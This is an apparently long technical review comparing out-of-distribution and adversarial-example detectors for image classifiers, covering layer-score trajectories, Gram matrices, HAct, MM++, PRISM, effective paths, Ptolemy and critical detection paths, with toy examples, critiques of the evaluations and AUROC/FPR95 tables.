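A curve could reveal an input whose scores look normal at every layer but change abnormally between layers. Suppose a network has five layers, and the scaled scores of ID images average 0.6 at each layer, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between scores is 0.9 for neighbouring layers, 0.81 for layers two apart, and so on, so ordinary curves change gradually. The two inputs below have the same five scores in different orders.

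| Input | Scores at layers 1 to 5 | Functional score | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 1.80 | 5.8 |
| Jumping | 0.65, 0.50, 0.70, 0.55, 0.60 | 1.80 | 41.7 |

Every score is within one standard deviation of the average, so a check on any single layer would accept both inputs. The functional detector also accepts both. Each input's scores sum to 3.0, and because the reference curve is flat, the detector multiplies that sum by 0.6 and gets 1.80, the average for ID images. The last column gives the Mahalanobis distance between the five scores, taken as a point, and the average curve. If the scores are Gaussian, a threshold of 11.07 accepts 95% of ID images, and only the jumping input exceeds it.

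With a reference curve that rises or falls, the functional detector would weight the layers differently and could tell the two inputs apart. It would still be a weighted sum, and Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that it is "equivalent to a multivariate linear model". Renumbering the layers in the same way for training and test images changes neither its scores nor the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance catches the jumping input because certain pairs of layers normally agree, and this doesn't depend on the order of the layers.

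Dadalto and colleagues tested this kind of distance on real curves from a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance between curves had an average AUROC of 80.1%, compared with 90.5% for the penultimate layer's score alone. Their weighted sum reached 92.4%. Three other general-purpose anomaly detectors, applied to the same curves, scored between 85.6% and 87.0%.

They suggest that these methods fail because the scores depend on one another in sequence. But the Mahalanobis distance did worst, even though it accounts for correlations between layers. A simpler explanation is that OOD images tend to have lower scores than ID images. The weighted sum flags only low scores, while a distance also flags ID images with unusually high scores.

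One optional step, smoothing the curves, would make the order of the layers matter, because smoothing depends on which layers are neighbours. Dadalto and colleagues proposed it because the curves became noisy when they took a score at every convolutional layer instead of every block. They plotted the smoothed curves but reported no detection results for them.

### Gram matrices and activation histograms

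Other detectors summarise each layer with a statistic and then combine the results. The Gram-matrix detector, which Sastry and Oore introduced in 2020, computes a Gram matrix for each layer. Each entry is the product of two channels' activations, summed over all positions, so it is large when both channels are active in the same places. The detector measures how far these entries deviate from their values on training images and combines the deviations across layers.

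It needs only in-distribution data, but its results vary widely. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, its AUROC averaged 97.55% on industrial inspection images with a ResNet-18 and 88.75% with a small transformer. On surgical video it was 36.46%, worse than random guessing.

*HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) measures the size of each connection's contribution, ignoring its sign, and builds a histogram of these sizes for each monitored layer. It compares an image's histograms with the average ones for the predicted class and flags the image if the difference is too large at any monitored layer. On ResNet-50, it monitors the final classification layer and the convolutional layer before it.

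The reported average FPR95 on four ImageNet OOD sets is 0.03%, compared with 20.70% for the next best method. There are several reasons to doubt the 0.03% figure.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tuned two settings on the same OOD sets they used for the final comparison. One is the cut-off below which the histogram ignores contributions, and the other is the share of channels to sample. On ResNet-50, the exact cut-off hardly mattered as long as it wasn't zero. For the convolutional layer, three nonzero values gave an FPR95 of 0.03%, while a cut-off of zero gave 23.26%. On MobileNet-v2, FPR95 ranged from 0.08% to 30.65% over 50 combinations of settings, and they reported the best one. They don't explain how they set the separate thresholds for the layers, and using test images to do so could have inflated the result.

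The FPR95 of 0.07% on Textures is suspiciously low. It means that the detector accepted about four images, assuming the full set of 5,640 was used. Dadalto and colleagues point out that Textures includes honeycombs and cobwebs, which overlap with ImageNet classes. A detector that responds to unfamiliar classes should accept some of these images, so one that rejects nearly all of them may be responding to another difference between the datasets, such as how the image files were prepared.

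HAct did less well when the ID and OOD images came from the same collection. With eight CIFAR-10 classes as ID and deer and ships as OOD, its best FPR95 was 24%, although this test used a much smaller network. Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 22 existing detectors doesn't include HAct. An independent test with all the settings fixed in advance would show whether the 0.03% result can be reproduced.

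### One model for several layers

A detector can also join the features of several layers into one vector and fit a single model to it. *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) does this to catch inputs that look familiar at each layer but not in combination.

MM++ uses the penultimate layer and one earlier layer, selected using the training data. At each candidate layer, it scales the features to length 1 and computes their within-class covariance. From this it calculates an entropy that is high when the features vary about equally in many directions and low when a few directions dominate. It divides the entropy by the number of features and selects the layer where the result drops most from the previous layer. The order of the layers therefore affects which layer it selects, but not how it scores an image.

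The detector joins the two normalised feature vectors and computes one Mahalanobis distance. Its covariance matrix covers relationships between features both within and across the layers, so there are no separate layer weights to choose. A matrix this large is hard to estimate reliably, so Hossain and colleagues stabilise it with shrinkage, which blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix to even out its extreme values. They use a formula to calculate the amount of shrinkage from the training data.

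They tested these steps on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to images of known classes, so the results measure detection of covariate shift, not of new classes. AUROC was 74.86% with the penultimate layer alone, 76.09% with two layers, and 84.35% with two layers and shrinkage. The comparison doesn't include a single layer with shrinkage, so shrinkage, rather than the second layer, may account for much of the improvement.

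Krumpl and colleagues' detector, PRISM, uses the outputs of all four stages of a convolutional network, or of every second block in a standard vision transformer. It averages each channel over its positions, scales each layer's vector to length 1 and joins the vectors. Principal component analysis then finds the 512 directions in which the training images vary most. PRISM computes the Mahalanobis distance within those directions and multiplies it by the squared length of the part of the joined vector that lies outside them. An image is therefore more likely to be flagged if it combines those directions in an unusual way or if more of its vector lies outside them.

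*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) combines features from the second and fourth stages of a ResNet-18 in a layer before classification. The network learns this combination during training, so the detector is not post-hoc. A second, small network turns the Mahalanobis distance and two other measures into a final score. Ray trained this second network on CIFAR-10 images, random noise and 5,000 SVHN images, then tested the detector on different SVHN images and more noise.

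Leaving SVHN out of that training hardly changed the average AUROC, which was 93.77% without it and 93.66% with it, though noise remained in both training and testing. Ray's comparison with simpler post-hoc detectors is less reliable, because those detectors ran on a network with 87% accuracy and the new detector ran on one with 93%.

| Detector | Layers | How it combines them | OOD data used to set it up |
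|---|---|---|---|
| Functional detector | Main blocks, penultimate features, logits | Sum weighted by average training scores | None |
| Gram matrices | Many layers | Combined deviations from training values | None |
| HAct | Final layer and one or two convolutional layers | Alarm if any layer exceeds its threshold | Cut-offs and sampling rate chosen on the test sets |
| MM++ | Penultimate and one earlier layer | One joint distance | None for the layer choice or covariance |
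| Ray's detector | Stages 2 and 4 | Mixture learned with the classifier | SVHN and noise, to train the final scoring network |
| PRISM | Four stages, or regularly spaced blocks | Equal-length vectors in one joint model | None |

### How much the extra layers add

The clearest evidence comes from comparing a multi-layer detector with a similar single-layer one. Krumpl and colleagues report results for PRISM's Mahalanobis distance without the second factor. This variant is close to a multi-layer version of Mahalanobis++. The table gives AUROC for this comparison and three others.

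| Comparison | OOD images | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional detector, DenseNet-121 | iNaturalist | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| | Textures | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ and MM++, ViT-B/16 | iNaturalist | 98.76% | 98.43% |
| | Textures | 89.26% | 97.00% |
| Ray's detector, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 89.67% | 89.55% |
| | SVHN | 89.88% | 91.63% |
| Mahalanobis++ and PRISM's distance | ImageNet tests | 89.42% | 89.94% |
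| | Medical tests | 84.09% | 91.42% |
| | Industrial tests | 91.61% | 95.21% |

Depth helps most when the OOD images differ in texture or come from a specialised domain. It adds little or nothing for unfamiliar species in iNaturalist or new classes in CIFAR-100. The medical tests fit this pattern because some of their near-OOD images show tissue from domains absent from the training data, and so differ in appearance as well as content.

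Using several layers can even be a disadvantage for near-OOD images. On SSB-hard, the full PRISM detector had an AUROC of 68.82% with a ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only the penultimate layer, reached 75.47%.

The sizes of the gains are less certain than the pattern. MM++ adds shrinkage as well as a layer, and PRISM adds principal component analysis. Ray's average gain across all three OOD sets was about one percentage point, roughly the standard deviation between training runs with different random seeds. Dadalto and colleagues report an average AUROC for the functional detector on the DenseNet-121 of 92.4% in the comparison with one layer and 93.2% in their main results, without explaining the difference.

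None of the six detectors uses the order of the layers when scoring an image, so these experiments provide no evidence that order adds anything to pooling the layers. The evidence for modelling correlations between layers is also weak. On ImageNet, MM++ averaged 92.18% AUROC, compared with 94.30% for X-Mahalanobis, which adds up separate layer scores. But X-Mahalanobis also fine-tunes the classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling correlations.

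A trajectory also doesn't identify the neurons or connections that produced its scores. Suppose a class mean at some layer is (1, 1). The feature vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a projection of length 1.41 in that direction, so they give the same point on the curve even though different neurons are active. The functional detector doesn't use the weights that carried those activations to the next layer.

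HAct uses the weights, but its histogram keeps only the sizes of the contributions. In the final layer of the small network, P and Q each have one contribution of 4 and five of zero, so their histograms are identical. P's 4 comes from the connection between h1 and A, while Q's comes from h3. To tell P from Q by their contributions, a detector has to record which connection supplied the 4.

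## Effective paths: tracing which connections produced the answer

An effective path records which connections supplied most of the predicted class's logit, so it can distinguish P's 4 from Q's. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, borrowed the idea from software engineering. Because a computer program has many branches, each run executes only some of its blocks of instructions, and a profiler records which sequences of blocks run most often. Qiu and colleagues treat a neural network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and record the part of the graph that led to the predicted class.

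The analogy is loose because a program skips the branches it doesn't take, while a network calculates every neuron for every image. To define a path, someone has to choose a rule for which parts of the network count, and different rules give different paths.

### Routing paths learned for each image

An earlier rule keeps the channels that the network needs to reproduce its answer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attach a gate to every channel, a number λ that multiplies the channel's output. A gate of 1 leaves the channel unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. For each image, gradient descent adjusts all the gates to make this quantity as small as possible:

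−Σ_i p_i · log q_i + γ · Σ_k λ_k

p_i is the original network's probability for class i, and q_i is the gated network's. The first sum is smallest when the two networks give the same probabilities. The second sum grows with every open gate, so it pushes the gates towards zero. Gates can't be negative, but they can exceed 1, which lets the remaining channels compensate for the missing ones.

The search starts with every gate at 1 and takes 30 steps. Among the steps that left the predicted class unchanged, it keeps the gate values from the one with the lowest loss. The list of these values is the image's critical data routing path.

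In VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, these paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average. When Wang and colleagues switched off only the top 1% of each image's critical channels, about 0.13% of all channels, accuracy dropped by 33.84%, so the gates do identify channels that the network needs to classify accurately.

The gates also select some channels that played no part in the original answer, because removing one neuron can switch on another. Suppose a neuron receives 1 from one channel and −3 from another. The sum is −2, so ReLU sets it to zero. If a gate closes the channel that sends −3, the sum becomes 1 and the neuron switches on. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) found that, among the top tenth of neurons that Wang and colleagues' method selected in VGG-16, about 8% had been off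 when the image passed through the unmodified network. The share was larger when the gates started at random values instead of 1. Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by their contribution to the output, since a neuron that is off contributes nothing.

Wang and colleagues used routing paths to detect adversarial examples. In one case, an attack made the network label a tabby cat "car wheel". The altered image's gates resembled those of the original photograph in the early layers and those of real car wheels in the late ones. When the target label was "tiger cat" instead, the paths hardly diverged, because the network uses much the same channels for both kinds of cat.

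For this reason they tested their detector only on targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. Untargeted attacks succeed with any wrong label and usually produce one similar to the true label. The detector is an ordinary classifier trained to distinguish the gate values of real and adversarial images. Its AUROC was between 87.9% and 91.9%, depending on the type of classifier and whether it was trained on one, five or ten images per class. The tiger cat case suggests that near-OOD images would also be hard to detect from routing paths, since the network will often give an unfamiliar animal the label of a similar one.

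### Tracing back from the predicted class

Qiu and colleagues replaced the search over gates with a direct calculation. It starts at the predicted class, whose logit is a sum of contributions. The algorithm ranks these contributions from largest to smallest and keeps the fewest whose total reaches a fraction θ of the logit. In symbols, it finds the smallest set K of inputs for which

Σ_{k in K} w_k · h_k ≥ θ · z

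where z is the logit, h_k is the activation of input k and w_k is its weight for the predicted class.

Suppose a logit of 10 is the sum of the contributions 6, 3, 2 and −1. With θ = 0.5, the target is 5, and the algorithm keeps only the connection that supplies 6. With θ = 0.8, the target is 8, and it keeps the 6 and the 3. With θ = 1, the target is 10, and it keeps the three positive contributions, which add up to 11. An effective path therefore includes only connections that raised the answer's score.

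The kept connections lead back to neurons in the previous layer. The algorithm repeats the calculation for each of these neurons, using the neuron's sum as the new z, and continues back to the first layer. The image's effective path is the set of connections and neurons the algorithm kept.

In the earlier example of two images with the same on/off pattern, a neuron received 2 and 0.4 from its inputs for the first image, and 0.4 and 2 for the second. With θ = 0.5, the target is 1.2 for both images, so the effective path keeps only the connection from the first input for the first image, and only the connection from the second input for the second image.

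In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer, so the algorithm ranks only the contributions from that patch. The layer applies the same weight at many positions in the image, and Qiu and colleagues count each position as a separate connection. A cat on the left of a photograph therefore uses different connections from a cat on the right, even if both rely on the same weights.

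Software-testing researchers use similar rules to choose the neurons in each layer that are most relevant to the output. *NPC* (2022) does this to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, and *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does it to locate faults in a network.

 *PathFinder* (2022) applies decision paths to finding outliers, on small networks for digits and faces.

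### Class paths and the small network

An effective path is a list of yes-or-no entries, so paths are easy to merge. The class path is the union of the effective paths of all correctly classified training images of that class, and it contains every connection that at least one of them used. To score a new image, the monitor calculates the share of the image's connections that lie inside the predicted class's path:

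similarity = |S ∩ S_c| / |S|

S is the set of connections in the image's effective path, and S_c is the set in the class path. A similarity of 1 means that every connection in the image's path is also in the class path.

In the small network, we only need to trace the final layer. Suppose h1 supplied at least half of the logit for every training image of class A. Then, with θ = 0.5, the class path contains only the connection from h1 to A.

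| Input | Contributions to A from h1, h2 and h3 | Half of the logit | Connection kept | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, an ordinary A image | 4, 0, 0 | 2 | h1 to A | 1 |
| Q, active only in h3 | 0, 0, 4 | 2 | h3 to A | 0 |
| R, far too strong in h1 | 12, 0, 0 | 6 | h1 to A | 1 |
| S, weak everywhere | 1, 0, 0.2 | 0.6 | h1 to A | 1 |

The monitor flags Q and accepts the other three, which gives an AUROC of 67%. R and S pass because the algorithm measures each contribution against the image's own logit. Tripling the features triples both the contributions and the target, so the same connections reach it. The on/off monitor and detectors that normalise the features also score R the same as P.

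Even Q's detection depends on the training images. If the features are Gaussian, h3 exceeds h1 in about 1.2% of A images. A single such image in the training set would add the connection from h3 to A to the class path and raise Q's similarity to 1. Stored on/off patterns have the same weakness.

Raising θ makes this worse. With θ = 0.9, any A image that gets more than a tenth of its logit from h3 adds that connection, and about half of A images do. But a low θ can miss unusual activations. An input with features (2, 0, 1.9) has a very unusual h3, but h1 supplies just over half of its logit, so with θ = 0.5 the path leaves h3 out.

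With θ = 0.5, the union of the paths for all training images from every class covered less than half of the connections in each of five networks. The share was 13.8% in LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, 22.2% in ResNet-50, and 41.7% in Inception-v4, the highest of the five.

Class paths also differ from one another. Qiu and colleagues compared them using the Jaccard coefficient, the number of connections two paths share divided by the number that appear in either. The coefficient averaged about 0.5 for pairs of digits in LeNet. The digit 1, with its simple shape, averaged about 0.35 against the others, while 5 and 8 reached 0.6.

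### Turning similarities into a detector

On MNIST, the similarity over the whole network was almost always 1 for ordinary test images and usually lower for adversarial ones. Qiu and colleagues needed a finer measure for deeper networks, so they calculated a separate similarity for each layer. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, attacks lowered the similarity most around the boundary between the two types.

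They also traced a second path for each image, starting from the class with the second-highest logit. After an attack, this runner-up is often the image's true class. An altered photograph of a cat that the network labels "dog" may still have "cat" in second place, and its path from "cat" fits the cat class path well. An ordinary image's runner-up is just another wrong class, so its second path fits less well. The detector combines both signs:

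score = Σ_l a_l · J_l − Σ_l b_l · J′_l

J_l is the similarity of the main path at layer l, and J′_l is the similarity of the runner-up's path at that layer. The weights a_l and b_l can't be negative. A low score marks the image as adversarial.

The second sum relies on an adversarial example's true class often ranking second, as "cat" might for an attacked photograph of a cat. If a photograph shows an animal the network never learned, its true class isn't among the known ones, so there is no reason to expect the path for its second-ranked class to fit unusually well.

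The weights are fitted on adversarial examples too. Qiu and colleagues pooled the examples from all the attacks they evaluated, fitted the weights on 10% of them and tested on the rest. The weights therefore depend on samples of every attack in the test, and only the paths fit their description of the method as requiring no knowledge of a specific attack. In a separate experiment, they fitted the detector on only some of the attacks, and it still worked well on the others. It therefore seems to depend little on particular attacks, but the experiment doesn't cover OOD images.

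### Results on adversarial examples

The table gives the detector's AUROC against five untargeted attacks. FGSM and BIM may change every pixel slightly, FGSM in one step and BIM in several. JSMA changes few pixels, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner keep the overall change small.

| Attack | LeNet on MNIST | AlexNet on ImageNet | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 86% | 88% |
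| BIM | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| JSMA | 95% | 85% | 89% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 85% | 89% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92% | 86% | 89% |

The ImageNet tests used only one image per class because generating adversarial examples took a lot of computation. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower results for BIM to the runner-up's path, which behaves differently under that attack. This suggests that a good part of the detector's accuracy depends on the runner-up.

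Larger changes were easier to detect. AUROC on AlexNet rose from 86% to 94% against a targeted version of Carlini-Wagner, which has to alter the image more to reach a chosen class. Against another attack, which covers part of the image with a printed-looking patch, AUROC was 80% for patches a tenth of the image's size and 90% for patches half its size.

Qiu and colleagues directly compared effective paths with only one other detector, which uses routing paths. Effective paths did better against all the untargeted attacks by a clear margin and against targeted attacks by a smaller one. Even a simple weighted sum of effective-path similarities did better than a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that used routing paths. One likely reason is that effective paths give the detector only two numbers per layer for each image, or 16 for AlexNet, while routing paths give it 1,152 for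 AlexNet and 15,104 for ResNet-50. The weighted sum's accuracy levelled off after about 100 training images, while routing paths needed many more.

This comparison doesn't show how effective paths rank against detectors that don't trace paths. Lee and colleagues also tested their Mahalanobis detector against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but on a different network and training set, so the results aren't comparable.

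### Unrecognisable images

Qiu and colleagues' closest test to OOD detection used images that are unrecognisable to people but still get a confident label. On LeNet, the detector flagged 93.85% of randomly generated images, but they don't report the false-alarm rate for that result. On AlexNet, its AUROC was 91%, higher than against any of the untargeted attacks. They conclude that effective paths let a network identify the range of inputs it can recognise.

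The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Meaningless images are an easy kind of far-OOD input, and even Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score separated noise from handwritten digits well. The pool of examples used to fit the weights may also have included some of the random images. The weighted sum did slightly worse with effective paths than with routing paths in two cases, these images and the patches. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that earlier path methods had not been applied to OOD images, and they try to fill that gap by testing paths with one neuron per layer.

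### How far back to trace

Qiu and colleagues tested different values of θ on AlexNet against the Carlini-Wagner attack. AUROC was 77% with θ = 0.1, 84% with 0.3 and 86% with 0.5, and stayed at 86% or 87% for every higher value. They chose 0.5 because it gives smaller paths than higher values do, with almost no loss in accuracy.

They also varied the number of layers, counting from the output. On AlexNet, accuracy levelled off after the three fully connected layers for every attack, and after one more layer, the last convolutional one, for the random images. The connections in the first four convolutional layers therefore added almost nothing.

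Stopping early also saves a lot of time. The table gives the average number of seconds needed to extract the path of one image.

| Network | Effective path, all layers | Effective path, last layers only | Routing path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.43 | 0.43 | 106.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.32 | 0.83 | 406.3 |

Routing paths take longest because each image needs its own search over the gates. Even the shortened effective path takes about 55 times as long on ResNet-50 as Olber and colleagues' binary patterns did. The hardware differed, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. At this speed, a path monitor could not process camera frames as fast as they arrive.

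### Ptolemy: paths as bitmasks

In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) describe a system of the same name, designed to make path monitoring fast enough to run alongside the network. It traces important neurons back from the predicted class using the same rule, but stores only the neurons, not the connections between them. Each path is a bitmask, a string with a 1 for every important neuron and a 0 for every other. Ptolemy builds a class path by combining the bitmasks of correctly classified training images with a bitwise OR, which puts a 1 wherever any of them has one. Engineers can add new training images later in the same way, without rebuilding the class path from scratch.

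In the small network, with θ = 0.5, P's bitmask is 100, Q's is 001 and S's is 100. S's on/off pattern is 110, but its bitmask leaves out h2 because h2 contributes nothing to class A. Dropping the connections makes no difference here. In a deeper network, it means Ptolemy doesn't record which of two important neurons in the next layer a given neuron supported.

To score an image, Ptolemy counts the 1s that the image's bitmask shares with the class path and divides by the number of 1s in the bitmask. A random forest of 100 decision trees then uses this similarity to label the image benign or adversarial. Gan and colleagues don't say which images they used to train the forest, but a classifier of this kind needs examples of both groups. Their test sets were half adversarial and half benign, with no images of unfamiliar classes. Like the weights in the earlier detector, the forest is therefore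 fitted to separate attacks from benign images, not to detect inputs outside the training distribution.

The monitor depends on class paths being distinct. Two class paths overlapped by 36.2% on average among ten random ImageNet classes in AlexNet, and by 61.2% among the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a ResNet18. Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to the classes, since CIFAR-10 has several similar animals and vehicles, while ten classes chosen at random from ImageNet's thousand are likely to be unrelated. Class paths grew little after about 100 images and never filled the whole network, so the problem with Q's rare connection may be less serious in practice than in the small network.

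If the 61.2% overlap is a Jaccard coefficient, as in the earlier work, two class paths of equal size share about 76% of their neurons. An image labeled "cat" that used a typical selection of neurons from the dog path would then have a similarity of about 0.76 to the cat path. An unfamiliar animal that resembles a cat would probably score even higher, so the monitor would have little basis for detecting near-OOD images.

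On AlexNet, averaged over five attacks, Ptolemy's AUROC was up to 2 points higher than that of the original effective-path detector and up to 10 points higher than that of routing paths. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Ptolemy's AUROC was 90.0%, compared with 89.8% for the original. Accuracy was highest at θ = 0.5, at 94%, compared with 86% at 0.1 and 91% at 0.9. Gan and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.9 to class paths including more neurons and overlapping more. They also tested Ptolemy against attackers who knew how it worked, and it still detected their images, but less accurately.

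### The cost of tracing, and what the cheap version gives up

In software, Ptolemy's basic algorithm added an overhead of 15.4 times running the network alone on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet-50. The main problems are storage and parallelism rather than the amount of arithmetic, since fewer than 5% of neurons are usually important and the algorithm ranks the inputs of only those. But it can't start until the network has chosen a class, so it has to store every contribution to every neuron until then, which takes between 9 and 420 times as much memory. Sorting is also much harder to split among parallel processors than the network's own multiplications.

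Gan and colleagues therefore designed additions to a neural-network chip, which enlarge it by 5.2%, and ways to choose the important neurons with less computation. One method replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold, so the chip compares each contribution with the threshold as soon as it calculates it and stores a single bit. Another works forwards, selecting each layer's most active neurons while the network calculates the next layer. The table gives their estimates, from simulating the chip, of the time per image relative to running the network alone.

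| Method | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, ranked contributions | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Backwards, fixed threshold in the first half of the network and ranking in the rest | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backwards, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forwards, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The 2% overhead in Gan and colleagues' abstract is the increase in running time for the forward method on AlexNet. On ResNet18, the same method more than doubles the running time, because the network is deeper and has a larger number of important neurons, which creates more extra work than the chip can do in parallel with its normal calculations. The method also used 16% more energy on AlexNet, because the extra work still uses energy when it runs in parallel.

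The forward method no longer traces connections and instead selects neurons with large activations, whether or not they contributed to the predicted class. Its bitmask is therefore close to the binary patterns of Olber and colleagues, but with a threshold above zero. Comparing it with the backward methods gives a rough measure of how much tracing helps. On AlexNet, the forward method's AUROC was 3 points below the original effective-path detector's, and the backward methods were up to 2 points above it, so tracing added at most about 5 points. On ResNet18, all four methods were within about 2 points of one another.

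Tracing back through only part of the network also saves time. On AlexNet, ranking contributions in just the last three layers gave virtually the same accuracy as ranking them in all eight, and took about 1.1 times as long as running the network alone. The partial trace is still linked to the predicted class but takes a fraction of the time of a full trace. This result agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that the useful part of the path lies near the output.

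## Critical detection paths: one neuron per layer, chosen by search

Qiu et al. and Gan et al. tested their paths almost entirely on adversarial examples. Zhao et al. also tested theirs on images of unfamiliar classes. Their critical detection path contains one neuron from each layer and is the same for every image the network assigns to a given class, whereas an effective path differs from image to image. The monitor checks whether the activations of those neurons are typical of training images of that class. A computer search chooses the neurons, and it needs examples of anomalies.

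### What counts as a path

Zhao and colleagues define a path as a sequence of neurons, one from each layer in order. In a convolutional layer, each channel counts as one neuron, and its value is the channel's average over all positions. Any such sequence counts as a path, so the 13 convolutional layers of a standard VGG-16, with between 64 and 512 channels each, give about 2 × 10³¹ possible paths.

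The definition allows any weight between two neurons in a path, even zero, in which case the first neuron has no direct effect on the second. The score doesn't use the weights directly, although they help produce the activations. As with the trajectory detectors, the order of the layers doesn't affect the score.

In the small network, a path consists of one feature and one logit, so there are six paths. The table shows three of them for class A. This example uses an ellipse fitted to the training images in place of Zhao and colleagues' model, so the numbers in the table are squared Mahalanobis distances. A threshold of 5.99 accepts 95% of ordinary A images.

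| Input | h1 and logit A | h2 and logit A | h3 and logit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, an ordinary A image | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Q, active only in h3 | 25.92 | 0.04 | 13.00 |
| R, far too strong in h1 | 70.72 | 32.04 | 0.20 |
| S, weak everywhere | 6.80 | 4.28 | 0.40 |

The path through h1 and logit A flags all three OOD inputs. The path through h2 and logit A flags only R, and the path through h3 and logit B flags only Q. The last two paths follow connections whose weight is zero, but the h3 path still flags Q because h3 itself is unusually high.

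### A one-class model for each path

For each path, Zhao and colleagues fit a support vector domain description (SVDD), a model that learns from normal examples alone. It looks for a small sphere that encloses most of the training points. Here a point x_i is the list of activations that training image i produces along the path. With n training images, the model chooses a centre a, a radius R and a slack value ξ_i for each image, so as to minimise

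R² + (1 / (nν)) · Σ_i ξ_i

subject to ‖x_i − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The slack is zero for a point inside the sphere. For a point outside, it is the amount by which the squared distance from the centre exceeds R². The constant ν, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily points outside are penalised. Reducing R² by a small amount lowers the first term by that amount, but raises the penalty by 1/(nν) times as much for every point outside. Shrinking the sphere therefore lowers the total only while fewer than nν points are outside. With ν = 0.1, at most a tenth of the training images fall outside.

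Real activations rarely fill a sphere, so SVDD usually measures closeness with a Gaussian kernel:

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²)

K is 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by s. With this kernel, the squared distance of a new point z from the centre becomes

1 − 2 · Σ_i α_i K(z, x_i) + constant

Fitting sets the weights α_i to zero for every training point strictly inside the boundary, and the remaining points are the support vectors. Only the middle term depends on z, so the model accepts z if it lies close enough to the support vectors. The accepted region can have an irregular shape, and the model needs no covariance matrix or Gaussian assumption.

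Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* that SVDD works poorly on high-dimensional data. Their earlier detector, which used SVDD, reduced each channel of one early layer to its average and combined the result with a second model for the logits. In their preliminary tests, the early layer was good at catching OOD images and noise, while the logits were better against some adversarial attacks. Critical detection paths take one neuron per layer, which gives SVDD only about 16 numbers for a 16-layer network and still covers its whole depth.

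### How the search works

The search for a class's path begins with a random neuron from each layer. It fits SVDD to the training images of that class, then scores a mixed set of normal images and anomalies. It sets a threshold that accepts 95% of the normal images and calculates the share of anomalies the threshold catches. Next, it picks a layer at random, swaps that layer's neuron for another and repeats the calculation. It keeps the swap only if the share has risen. The path that remains after 5,000 steps is a critical detection path.

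The search is closer to hill climbing than to the genetic evolution and mutation that Zhao and colleagues describe, because it keeps one path at a time and never combines two. It can get stuck on a path that no single swap improves. For example, if the anomalies in the mixed set all resemble Q and the search in the small network starts from h3 and logit B, that path already detects all of them. No swap can do better, so the search keeps the path even though it misses R.

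To depend less on where a single search starts, Zhao and colleagues repeat the search until they have 21 paths for each class. The models for the predicted class score each new image, and the detector rescales their scores to a common range. Each path votes to accept or reject the image. If all 21 accept, the final score is the highest of the 21, and if all reject, it is the lowest. If they disagree, it is the median score of the paths in the majority. The detector compares the final score with a threshold for the class.

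A majority vote of the three paths in the table would flag Q and R, each by two votes to one. It would accept S, because only one path detects it.

Going from one path to three gave most of the benefit of voting. On MNIST, voting helped more against PGD, an attack that alters the pixels in many small steps, than against FGSM. The paths' scores were less correlated on PGD images, so each path could catch some images that the others missed.

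### Results on unfamiliar classes

Zhao and colleagues tested LeNet on MNIST, and a VGG-16 and a ResNet on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They tested each network against two or four OOD datasets, for 18 tests in total. They report the percentage of OOD images caught when the detector accepts 95% of normal images, so FPR95 is 100% minus that figure.

They also turned two existing methods, neuron path coverage and the effective path, into detectors of the new kind. Neuron path coverage is the software-testing method that keeps the neurons most relevant to the output. From the neurons that each method kept for a class, they drew 21 lists of one neuron per layer at random, without a search. They then fitted SVDD to the activations and combined the results by vote.

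The table gives results for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as the OOD images, followed by averages over all 18 tests.

| Detector | AUROC on SVHN | FPR95 on SVHN | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.01% | 72.11% | 93.7% | 39.4% |
| ODIN | 91.92% | 56.42% | 95.9% | 24.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, reduced version | 85.56% | 76.72% | 91.3% | 43.5% |
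| SVDD on one early layer | 97.22% | 12.23% | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| SVDD on an early layer and the logits (2021) | 96.71% | 26.74% | 98.9% | 6.0% |
| Effective-path similarity | 78.06% | 73.95% | 88.1% | 38.6% |
| Activations on neurons from path coverage | 94.73% | 35.00% | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Activations on neurons from effective paths | 95.36% | 32.00% | 98.5% | 7.7% |
| Critical detection paths | 97.82% | 9.31% | 99.6% | 1.5% |

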